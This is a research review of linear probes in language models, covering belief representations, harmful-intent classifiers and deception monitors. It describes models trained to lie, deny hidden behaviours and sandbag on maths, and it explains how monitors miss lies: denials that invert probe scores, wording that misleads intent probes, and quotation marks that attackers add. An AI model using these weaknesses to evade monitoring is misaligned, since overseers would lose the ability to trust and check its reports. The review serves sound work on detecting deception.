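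Zhu and colleagues also steered the model along a direction for false statements that the character believes. Accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while a random direction left it at 33%. Accuracy on questions about true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that, in models that process images as well as text, probes on attention heads can also detect a character's belief.

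In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used texts that gave an object one colour in reality and another in one of nine alternative settings, including reported speech, a painting and someone's belief. Each text then mentioned the object again, as in "Consider the cup." At that mention, linear probes in Qwen2.5-3B recovered the alternative colour with 89% to 95% accuracy, depending on the setting, compared with 25% for guessing. With more varied wording, accuracy fell to between 69% and 84%. In the painting version, probes recovered the real colour with 96% accuracy.

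The model therefore doesn't simply overwrite the real colour with the reported one. But the probes may partly have detected which colours appeared in the text. When a second object had its own two colours, probes at the first object recovered the second object's colours almost as well as the first object's own.

In a companion paper, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), the same researchers studied which part of a model determines whose view it reports. They used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", followed by either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They first found a small set of directions that controlled the model's answer about Anna's belief. Changing the activation along these directions also changed answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of the full effect in three models, so the stored colour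 worked much the same way for both questions.

A different set of directions at the last token of the question determined which colour the model gave. Removing the belief direction from OLMo-2-7B cut accuracy on Anna's belief from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality direction cut accuracy on the facts from 100% to 2%.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe at the colour word perfectly distinguished words from the belief clause from words in the reality clause, from layer 1 onwards. Because it succeeded so early, the probe may have detected only nearby words such as "believes". A probe at the colour word can therefore detect the attribution even though the model selects between the two views later, when it reaches the question.

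Each of these probes was trained for the perspective it had to read, so the results don't show what an ordinary truth probe does with "Tom says the Earth is flat". The closest cautionary result is from CCS. When a prompt mentioned both a film review's sentiment and Alice's opinion of the film, CCS tracked Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. *Speaking of Language* (2026) lists as an open question whether the difference between use and mention can be traced to a model's internal representations.

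### Do intent probes read the purpose or the wording?

Developers want intent probes because they can detect misuse with little compute. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on the last token of malicious and ordinary requests. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same datasets, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases also scored between 84% and 100%.

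To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased these harmless rewrites. The table shows accuracy for probes trained on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and AdvBench, a set of harmful ones.

| Test requests | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
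|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out originals | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Harmless rewrites | 24.4% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| Harmless rewrites, paraphrased | 82.7% | 96.0% | 99.8% |

Across four malicious datasets, the probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless rewrites. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes relied on how the instructions were phrased. They also found that, in a test set called XSTest, probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

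These experiments show that phrasing and trigger words can each cause false alarms, but not how much each contributed to the original accuracy. The recovery after paraphrasing is also ambiguous. When Wang and colleagues tested probes on malicious datasets absent from training, the probes caught at most 43% of the requests and sometimes none. The probes apparently tend to classify unfamiliar text as benign, so they could have classified the paraphrased harmless requests correctly just because the wording was unfamiliar. Paraphrasing the harmful originals as well would have tested this.

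The models themselves did much better when asked directly whether a request was safe. They were at least 96.5% accurate on two malicious datasets and two ordinary ones, so the information was available to them, although this comparison didn't include the harmless rewrites.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports more positive results, with a linear direction for harmful intent found in 12 models. The direction also worked on three harm benchmarks not used to fit it. But it depended on how the researchers read the activations. At the same layer, the direction from the last token was nearly perpendicular to the direction from the maximum over all tokens, and removing the first hardly affected the second.

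Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of measure, because accuracy depends on the cut-off and AUROC doesn't. Schwarz (2026) measured both in *The Entanglement Wall*, using 450 pairs of requests. Each pair had one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic. For example, a request to deploy malware shares much of its vocabulary with a request to analyse it during an authorised investigation. Language models generated the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them by hand.

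Schwarz trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca in five models, then tested them on 70 of the pairs. AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on broad data to between 0.70 and 0.86. The harmful request still scored higher than its legitimate partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But at their original cut-offs, the probes blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests as well as 94% to 100% of the harmful ones. Other types of probe blocked at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

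Trigger words alone can't explain this result, because Schwarz's original probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless questions. The probes seem to have detected risky subject matter without reliably distinguishing people's reasons for discussing it.

Training on matched pairs largely solved the problem in the three models Schwarz tested. Probes reached an AUROC of 0.98 or more on held-out pairs, and 0.93 to 0.98 on two other collections. But a classifier based on word frequencies also reached 0.955 after the same kind of training, so the wording of even matched requests gives clues to their labels. A probe can also detect only the purpose that the text and its context reveal, so it can't check whether someone who claims to be an authorised investigator is telling the truth.

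### Does asking for a classification help?

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign, and read the probe at the end of that instruction. On datasets left out of training, the average AUROC rose by 0.038 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.032 in Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.006 in Qwen3.5-9B, where it was already high.

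Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well, with gains of 0.036, 0.027 and 0.012. The benefit therefore came mostly from asking for a classification, and David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself. The effect resembles that of "Answer:" on truth directions. The position is promising for quoted requests because it comes after the whole message, but the study didn't test quoted requests separately.

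### Negated requests

A negated request asks how to prevent something, as in "How do I avoid making toxic gas when I clean the bathroom?" A probe that ignored "avoid" would treat it as a request to make toxic gas. None of these studies reports results for negated requests as a group. The closest examples are the legitimate requests in Schwarz's pairs, some of which involve defensive work.

Researchers can label a negated fact by reversing the original label, but this doesn't work for such requests. "How do I avoid getting caught after a burglary?" is harmful despite the word "avoid". A probe that lowered its score at that word would stop flagging the question about cleaning but might miss the one about burglary. A test should include both harmless and harmful questions about avoiding an outcome, along with matching questions that ask how to cause it.

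### When one passage determines the score

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested probes for requests to carry out cyberattacks. Its main test sets don't include quoted requests as a category. The closest category is "hard negatives", which are harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach. The probes were trained on other hard negatives.

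The paper's results also show why how a probe combines tokens matters for quotation. MultiMax has several scoring heads and adds up the highest token score from each, instead of averaging the scores of all tokens. The probe the researchers selected for further study averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

| Probe | Hard negatives flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks missed in long prompts |
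|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 11.4% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| MultiMax | 4.7% | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| Selected probe | 6.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Averaging a probe's scores across tokens almost always missed an attack request inside a long prompt because the harmless text around it diluted the score. Taking the maximum solves this but risks flagging requests that are only quoted. If a message begins with a quoted attack request and then asks for a translation, the later words can't lower the maximum. If the request for a translation comes first, the activations inside the quotation can reflect it, and a probe could learn to give them lower scores.

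*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found a related problem: most of its probes flagged conversations about strategy in games because of isolated keywords. A probe that combined evidence from broader context correctly classified some harmless conversations that the others misclassified.

### What happened with text classifiers

Classifiers that read text directly had trouble with quotation before researchers studied the problem in intent probes. Gligorić and colleagues studied counterspeech, in which people challenge hateful or misleading claims and often repeat them to do so, as in "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". They tested older classifiers, as well as GPT models given a prompt, on counterspeech and on the statements it responded to.

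When asked whether a text used harmful language or only mentioned it, GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of counterspeech against hate and 23% of counterspeech against misinformation. The table shows how often systems wrongly labelled counterspeech as hate speech or misinformation.

| System | Labelled hate speech | Labelled misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20.0% | Not tested |
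| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4, taught the distinction | 1.6% | 4.2% |

GPT-4 made the second kind of error in 15.8% of cases where it had confused mention with use, but in only 4.5% of the others. It labelled 25% of counterspeech that contained quotation marks as misinformation, compared with 9.8% of the rest. This may be because people tend to quote the most extreme language word for word.

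To teach models the distinction between making a statement and quoting one, Gligorić and colleagues defined it in the prompt, gave examples and told the model to reason step by step. GPT-4 then caught slightly less of the real hate speech (77.6%, down from 80.0%) and misinformation (89.6%, down from 92.0%). These models are old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. The equivalent remedy for a probe would be to add quoted examples to the training data, labelled by what the writer is doing with them.

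### The crossed tests that are missing

Direct tests of probes on quotation are scarce. A test for truth could start with a text in which Tom argues that the Earth is flat and Ana argues that it is round. The probe would then score four reports:

| Report | Is the content true? | Is the report true? |
|---|---|---|
| Tom says the Earth is flat. | No | Yes |
| Tom says the Earth is round. | Yes | No |
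| Ana says the Earth is flat. | No | No |
| Ana says the Earth is round. | Yes | Yes |

With many such sets, a probe that tracked only the content would have an AUROC of 1 for the content and 0.5 for the report, and a probe that tracked only the report would have the reverse. Whether the report is true is an exclusive-or of the speaker and the content, so a linear probe could track the report's truth only if the model had already combined the two. The opening text should word each view differently from the reports, so that the probe can't succeed by recognising a repeated sentence.

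To test whether a probe detects harmful intent, researchers could put harmful and harmless requests in quotation marks, then ask the model either to answer each request or to translate it into French. The probe should give a high score only when the user wants a harmful request answered. Because every request is quoted, the probe could not treat quotation marks as a sign that the user means no harm, which matters because an attacker can add them too.

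A probe could pass this test by adding separate scores for the harmful content and the instruction to answer, just as it can classify "and" sentences by adding up their true parts. Researchers should also check whether the instruction changes the score more for harmful quotations than for harmless ones. They should place the instruction before the quotation in half of the messages and after it in the rest, and read the probe at both the closing quotation mark and the end of the message. When the instruction comes last, the score at the closing quotation mark must be the same for both instructions, because the model hasn't read the instruction yet.

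## How well do probes detect deliberate deception?

Suppose a chatbot has learned a user's gender but writes "I don't know your gender". The sentence is false. It is also a lie if the model represents it as false, and deceptive if its purpose is to leave the user with a false belief.

A speaker can also deceive without lying. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives the example of Mr. Bronston, a witness in an American court case. An examiner asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but he had also had personal accounts, and his answer suggested that he hadn't.

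It is unclear whether language models have intentions, so researchers usually train probes on labels that are easier to check:

| Probe | What it learns to separate |
|---|---|
| Truth probe | True sentences from false ones |
| Instruction-pair probe | The same sentence after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Answers to "did you lie?" after an honest reply and after a lie that the prompt asked for |

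None of these probes was trained on examples of a model misleading someone for its own reasons, so whether they can detect deliberate deception depends on how well they transfer to such cases.

### Training on instructions to deceive

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) developed the instruction-pair probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Two later papers that rebuilt it, *Did you lie?* and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe roughly the same method:

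1. Take a simple factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
2. Present it as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to play an honest person and once after an instruction to play a dishonest one.
3. Leave out the end of the statement, so that the probe sees "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the activations, to predict which instruction the model received.
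5. Score a new reply by averaging the probe's scores over its tokens.

This design largely avoids the problem that affected early truth probes. Each statement appears after both instructions, so its truth, its topic and any "not" it contains are the same in both classes. If the instruction moves the activation by u in one class and by −u in the other, the difference between the class averages is 2u, and the contributions of truth and polarity cancel. The training data therefore contain no correlation between "not" and dishonesty for the probe to learn.

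The probe did very well on scenarios outside its training data, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 according to Jayabahu. The scenarios included models that concealed insider trading and models that deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations (sandbagging).

A monitor also needs a cut-off score for flagging replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* could reproduce this only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The code set the cut-off using the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all ordinary replies, although a reply is classified by its average score. With a cut-off based on whole replies, the share of deceptive replies caught on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. This cut-off was stricter, so the original one must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary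 replies. The AUROCs are unaffected because they don't depend on a cut-off.

The probe also flagged some completely honest replies, and later work found that it often flagged fiction and role-play. Composition could explain the false alarms on fiction, since a false sentence in a novel is not a lie, but a probe that missed the fictional frame would flag it as one. Composition can't explain the false alarms on honest text with no such frame. A similar detector, described earlier, also fired on correct code, which suggests these probes partly detect how a text differs from plain statements of fact.

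### Do instruction pairs capture intent?

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained 2,000 versions of the probe on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instruction pair, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens used. The table shows how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained.

| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
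| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The paper concludes that instruction pairs capture the intent to deceive. It argues that changing the instructions changes the kind of deception the model is preparing for, while changing the statements changes only the subject matter. Probes that had learned the subject matter should have been sensitive to the statements, but the probes were mainly sensitive to the instructions.

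The content of the training statements hardly affected the probes' performance, even when the alternative training sets included negated sentences, conditionals or no statements at all. This is largely because the design puts each statement in both classes. The result doesn't show that the probes can handle a lie containing "not", because the experiment varied the operators in the training data but did not compare negated with affirmative lies in the tests.

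Showing that the probes detect intent is harder, because they could also separate the two classes by the wording of the instruction. To rule this out, we need honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt. A probe for intent should score the two replies differently, while one that detected only the instruction would give them the same score.

MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, comes close to this test. On its questions about known facts, the probe with the default instructions had an AUROC of only 0.374. The same probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the model is explicitly told to convince the user of something false, which suggests that it depends heavily on explicit instructions to lie. With instructions about giving a convenient answer instead of an accurate one, the AUROC on MASK rose to 0.697, so some instruction pairs capture more than the default pair.

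An AUROC of 0.374 means the probe tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who is asked whether the company knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The default probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. The paper suggests the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

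This failure could be a case of composition in which the role, rather than negation, acts as the operator. Whether a reply fits the role depends on both its truth and what the role requires, so a probe that tracks fit will score the lie higher when the role requires lying. Persona prompts cause similar inversions in truth probes. The paper bases this explanation on individual examples and does not test it by changing the role while keeping the answer fixed.

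### One probe for every kind of deception?

The same paper tested whether a single probe could detect deception across ten datasets, including role-play, sandbagging and disinformation. It used instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as white lies, evasion and forgery, plus other pairs that varied the wording.

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Default instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
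| Best deception-type probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

Choosing a better universal probe improved performance by 0.032, while matching a probe to each dataset improved it by 0.108. The larger gain is an overestimate because it comes from picking the best of 16 probes on the same data used to measure their performance, so some of the chosen probes will have scored best by chance.

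Two checks suggest that luck doesn't explain all of it. The probe that did best on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The researchers also generated a test set for each of the 16 types of deception. The matching probe beat the default one on 12 but ranked among the top three on only eight, so knowing the type in advance helps less reliably than choosing a probe afterwards.

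Many of the types may not be distinct inside the model. The probe scores for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of about 0.85.

Linear probes trained directly on each of the ten datasets had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of them. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive replies, though such probes can also rely on clues specific to one scenario. These comparisons give no evidence that negation is why a universal probe falls short, and the datasets differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of any operator.

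### Models trained to lie

When a prompt asks a model to lie, a probe could detect the request instead of the lie. *Did you lie?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore compared prompted lies with lies that models had learned through training.

For the prompted lies, the researchers used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They added one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The correlation between balanced accuracy and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, depending on the detector. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly passed.)

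Lies are harder to label when a model has been trained to tell them. If researchers train a model to say that the sky is green, the model may represent this as true, or it may produce the sentence as a reflex without representing it as false. Either way, the sentence is false but not a lie. The paper examined seven existing families of models trained to behave deceptively and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs that would make their false statements lies. For example, one earlier model that was supposed to believe its user was female assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

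The researchers trained 13 models based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each had one of seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations on AI safety or underperforming on maths questions asked in English. The models acknowledged the behaviour in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers. The researchers kept only the replies where the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

Three of the seven behaviours were also tested to see whether the belief affected tasks unlike those in the training data. A model that believed its user was female used feminine forms when it translated the user's words into French. The models with beliefs about gender acted on them in 60% of such cases when based on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when based on Qwen 3.6. The models trained to underperform on maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions. This is good evidence that the belief was more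 than a rehearsed answer, although it doesn't prove that the model held the belief during each denial.

The table compares median results for prompted and trained lies. The third detector is based on a pattern in the probabilities of answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions posed after a reply. It doesn't use activations.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
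|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A language model that read the written reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars. But the researchers had selected replies whose reasoning revealed the belief, which made the language model's task easier.

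The balanced accuracy of the instruction-pair probe fell almost to chance, at 0.52, but its AUROC was 0.75, so it still ranked a lie above an honest reply three times out of four. Much of the problem was therefore the cut-off, which the researchers had set to flag 1% of ordinary replies. If the probe also flagged 1% of the honest replies in this test, it caught only about 5% of the lies.

The instruction-pair probe also did poorly when the researchers put the gender instructions in a prompt instead of training the models to lie. Its balanced accuracy was still about 0.5 and its AUROC was 0.68, so it seems to transfer poorly to this kind of lie whether the lie is prompted or trained. The Did-You-Lie probe scored between 0.90 and 0.93 on the prompted versions, so its weaker results on the trained models probably come from the training.

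### Could the word "not" explain these failures?

Many of the trained models' lies are denials, such as "I don't have any information about your gender". The honest replies in the test are often denials too, because the control questions ask about things the model really doesn't know, such as the user's age.

| Reply | Embedded content | Lie? |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know your gender." | The model knows the user's gender: true | Yes |
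| "I don't know your age." | The model knows the user's age: false | No |

A probe that ignored "not" and treated true content as a sign of honesty would rate the lie as more honest than the honest reply, so its AUROC would fall below 0.5. The median AUROCs were well above 0.5, so this inversion can't be the main explanation.

A constant shift is more plausible. If "not" moved every denial towards "honest" by the same amount, honest and deceptive replies alike could fall below the cut-off. Balanced accuracy would then drop to about 0.5, while the AUROC would stay the same. This could explain part of the fall in balanced accuracy, but so could any other difference between questions about a model's own behaviour and the ordinary replies used to set the cut-off. To test whether negation is responsible, researchers could compare denials with affirmative lies from the same models, such as "I treat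 all users the same".

Later work also shows that probes can detect lies phrased as denials. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a non-linear probe on far more data and reached a median AUROC of 0.94 on the same seven behaviours, even though both the lies and the honest replies were denials.

Another benchmark gives a stronger reason to suspect negation. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested several kinds of probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, at one fifth and two thirds of its depth. The table shows the AUROCs for the logistic regression probes.

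| Test | What a lie looks like | One fifth | Two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | A false claim about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Gender secret | Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Harmful question, multiple choice | Choosing an answer it believes is wrong | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Harmful question, open-ended | Denying that it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 |

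In the open-ended test, the lie is a denial and the honest reply is presumably an admission, so polarity predicts the label, unlike in the test with two kinds of denial. A probe that associated "I don't know" with honesty would rank nearly every pair in the wrong order, as this one did.

Other results suggest that negation is not the whole explanation. Moustafa and colleagues also tried a probe designed to handle negation, based on Bürger and colleagues' truth and polarity directions. It did no better on the open-ended test, with AUROCs of 0.14 and 0.15, although a polarity direction learned from other text might not match the way this model denies knowledge. The multiple-choice test involved no denial, yet the AUROC in the deeper layer was also well below 0.5. Both tests involve dangerous topics, so the probes may have associated some feature of harmful requests with honesty or deception.

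Composition could therefore explain the open-ended result, but the experiment doesn't show that it does. A probe trained on that same dataset reached an AUROC of about 0.95, but this result is also inconclusive because the probe could have just detected whether the model said yes or no.

### Misleading without saying anything false

Berger tested whether truth probes catch deception that involves no false statement, as in the Bronston case. The test has 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that is not false. For a question about what a hippopotamus eats, the misleading answer is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey, which suggests that the hippopotamus is a predator.

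Berger asked three small models to deceive without lying by choosing from a list of answers. After seeing two examples, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading answer for 74 of the 97 questions and Llama-3.1-8B for 67. Mistral-7B chose it for only 22, no better than chance. This shows that some models can recognise a misleading answer when asked to pick one, not that they tend to mislead people.

Berger then trained truth probes on the outputs of attention heads and applied them to all the answers, whether or not the model had chosen them. One version used bare statements, and the other placed each statement in a short dialogue as the answer to a question. The table shows how often the probes flagged each kind of answer.

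| Model | Training text | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | Dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |

The probes trained on bare statements missed roughly half of the misleading answers. The sentence about predators is true, so even a perfect truth probe would give it a high score and miss the false belief that the listener infers from it. This failure does not involve negation or any other operator.

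More surprisingly, the probes flagged many misleading answers. Berger suggests that probes trained on dialogues may pick up deceptiveness as well as falsehood. But these probes were trained only on true and false answers, not misleading ones. They might instead have learned to detect replies that don't properly answer the question, a fault many of the misleading answers share. Adding harmless but irrelevant replies to the test would help distinguish between these explanations.

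Berger proposes the more direct approach of probing what the model represents the listener as believing. A reply would count as deceptive if the model represented it as giving the listener a false belief. The experiments with stories about Noor and the oat milk suggest that models hold some of this information, but those experiments concern the beliefs of characters, not those of the user the model is talking to.

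### When the conversation continues after the lie

A probe can also fail because it reads from the wrong place in the text. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens turned 5,202 true and false statements into conversations, using Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. Some conversations ended with the statement, and others continued with small talk. They call every false statement a lie, so their results concern falsehood rather than intent to deceive.

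Their probes read the last token of the conversation. The probes trained on bare statements and those mentioned earlier, which were trained on short conversations, both worked well when the conversation ended with the falsehood but poorly when small talk followed it.

Negation doesn't explain this failure. The training data contained both affirmative and negated statements, and the TTPD classifier, which accounts for polarity, also transferred poorly to the longer conversations.

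Ichmoukhamedov and Martens suspected that small talk draws the model's attention away from the falsehood, so they ended every conversation, in both training and testing, with a fixed phrase asking the model to consider whether the conversation contained a lie. The probes then transferred much better to the longer conversations but did slightly worse on some of the shorter ones. A phrase asking the model to count letters also helped, though less, so part of the improvement must come from ending every conversation the same way. The rest probably comes from asking about truth, which fits the earlier finding that asking for a judgement changes how a model represents truth.

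Because tokens cannot attend to later tokens, the activation at the end of the false statement is the same whether or not the conversation continues. A probe that scored each reply at its own last token would give the same result in both kinds of conversation.

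## What would these failures do to a deception monitor, and which repairs have been tested?

A deception monitor scores a model's replies as the model works and flags those above a cut-off for people or another system to check. Many of the lies it needs to catch are denials. If a model trades on inside information and then writes "I did not use the confidential tip", the lie is a negated sentence. A model that never used the tip could honestly write the same words, so the monitor can't treat "not" as a sign of either lying or honesty.

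### How a good average can hide a complete reversal

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a probe is meant to score lies above honest statements, and its AUROC is 0.95 on affirmative sentences and 0.05 on negated ones. A tenth of the lies and a tenth of the honest statements are negated. Negated lies score like affirmative honest statements, and negated honest statements score like affirmative lies.

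The overall AUROC compares every lie with every honest statement:

| Pair | Share of pairs | AUROC | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both affirmative | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.7695 |
| Both negated | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| One of each | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

The AUROC for mixed pairs is 0.5 because affirmative lies have the same score distribution as negated honest statements, and negated lies have the same distribution as affirmative honest statements. The overall AUROC is 0.86. Someone who saw only that figure would think the probe was fairly good, although it ranks a tenth of the material almost perfectly backwards.

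### Why inversion is worse than noise at a fixed cut-off

Suppose also that the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and that developers set the cut-off to flag 1% of honest affirmative statements. The monitor then flags these shares:

| | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 50% | 1% |
| Honest statements | 1% | 50% |

With 100 lies among 10,000 honest statements, the monitor would flag about 635 statements. About 500 of these would be honest denials, 90 other honest statements and 45 affirmative lies. It would probably miss all ten negated lies.

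If the scores for negated sentences were random, the monitor would flag dishonest and honest denials at the same rate. That would waste reviewers' time, but a denial that passed would be no more likely to be a lie than any other. With the inverted probe, a denial that passes is about twice as likely to be a lie as a denial picked at random.

Real data show a similar pattern in the inverted probes that Moustafa and colleagues tested on false denials of dangerous knowledge. At the default cut-off, five kinds of probe caught at most 1% of the lies. Lowering the cut-off would mostly have added false alarms, because the honest replies scored higher than the lies.

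Flipping the sign of the logistic regression probe at two thirds of the model's depth would raise its AUROC on these denials from 0.13 to 0.87, but lower it from 0.84 to 0.16 on the game in which the model makes false claims about itself. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) likewise notes that a probe can be nearly perfect on the kind of data it was trained on and below chance elsewhere.

The monitor therefore has to identify the case before it can choose a sign. This may be feasible for simple sentences with "not", since linear probes can detect polarity very accurately. But "I traded only on public information" makes much the same denial without a negation word. Sometimes the right sign depends on whether the model is deceiving someone, which is what the monitor is meant to detect.

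### When honest behaviour is the only training data

Jayabahu studied this last problem with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival asks for it, and the model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the other one. Each trial assigns new letters to the two values, so a probe can't succeed by detecting which letter the model is about to write.

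| User | Secret value | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the secret value and the expected answer are always the same, so training a probe to detect the truth gives the same weights as training one to detect the expected answer (perfect aliasing). On rival trials, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the expected answer must add up to 1.

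Jayabahu trained several models by reinforcement learning. In the original version, a model earned 1 point for a truthful answer to an ally and lost 1 for a false one. With a rival, it earned 1.5 points for a false answer and lost 2 for a truthful one. Jayabahu instead instructed other models to deceive rivals. The table shows how well probes at the final layer detected the true value on rival trials.

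| Model | Source of the deception | Trained on allies only | Trained on allies and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Rewards | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Rewards | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Rewards | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The first row is an average over three training runs. Mistral-7B never learned to lie selectively and gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret value was, so its probe did not invert.

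Probes trained on both kinds of trial could still recover the true value, although an AUROC of 0.006 could easily be taken as a sign that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. Jayabahu compares the ally and rival roles to polarity in Bürger and colleagues' account, where the corresponding remedy is to train on both affirmative and negated statements.

Jayabahu's test of the repair did not control for the amount of training data, since the mixed set had 700 examples instead of roughly 350. The extra data is unlikely to fully explain the result, because adding more ally trials would still have left the two labels identical. Jayabahu also did not keep the mixed probes' scores on ally trials, so the results don't directly show that one probe worked for both roles.

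A more serious limit is that the prompt states the secret value, so the mixed probe may be detecting a copy of it. In a harder version of the task, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma model told to deceive, the mixed probe's AUROC was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is hard to explain by copying. But when Jayabahu applied mixed probes trained on the original task to the harder one in a reward-trained Gemma model, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, so training on both contexts had repaired the probe for the original task without making it a general truth probe.

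Repairing the monitor by training on deceptive contexts also requires labelled cases of deception, and developers may have none from a model that nobody has caught lying.

Testing a probe on honest replies can't replace testing it on deceptive ones. Jayabahu tested two probes on one version of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B. Both were trained on ally trials, one from that version and the other from a different version. Both were 100% accurate with allies, but with rivals their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986 respectively. A developer who tested only honest replies would have had no reason to prefer either probe.

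None of these experiments scored negated, quoted or hypothetical statements.

### Training on many kinds of text

An earlier approach was to train probes on varied datasets, because a misleading feature would rarely match truth in all of them. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, such as question answering and summarisation. It trained probes on 41 of them and tested the probes on the other eight, which came from tasks not used in training.

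| Training data | Average accuracy on other datasets, LLaMA-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 51–54% |
| 41 datasets | 69–70% |

The probes trained only on TruthfulQA were 77% to 82% accurate on TruthfulQA itself, so most of what they learned did not transfer. With varied training data, a probe on Mistral-7B that used the difference between averages reached 77%. Asking LLaMA-2-7B-chat directly whether each answer was correct gave 65%, so the probes' advantage on that model was modest. Liu and colleagues found that 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, and concluded that the variety of training data matters more than the amount.

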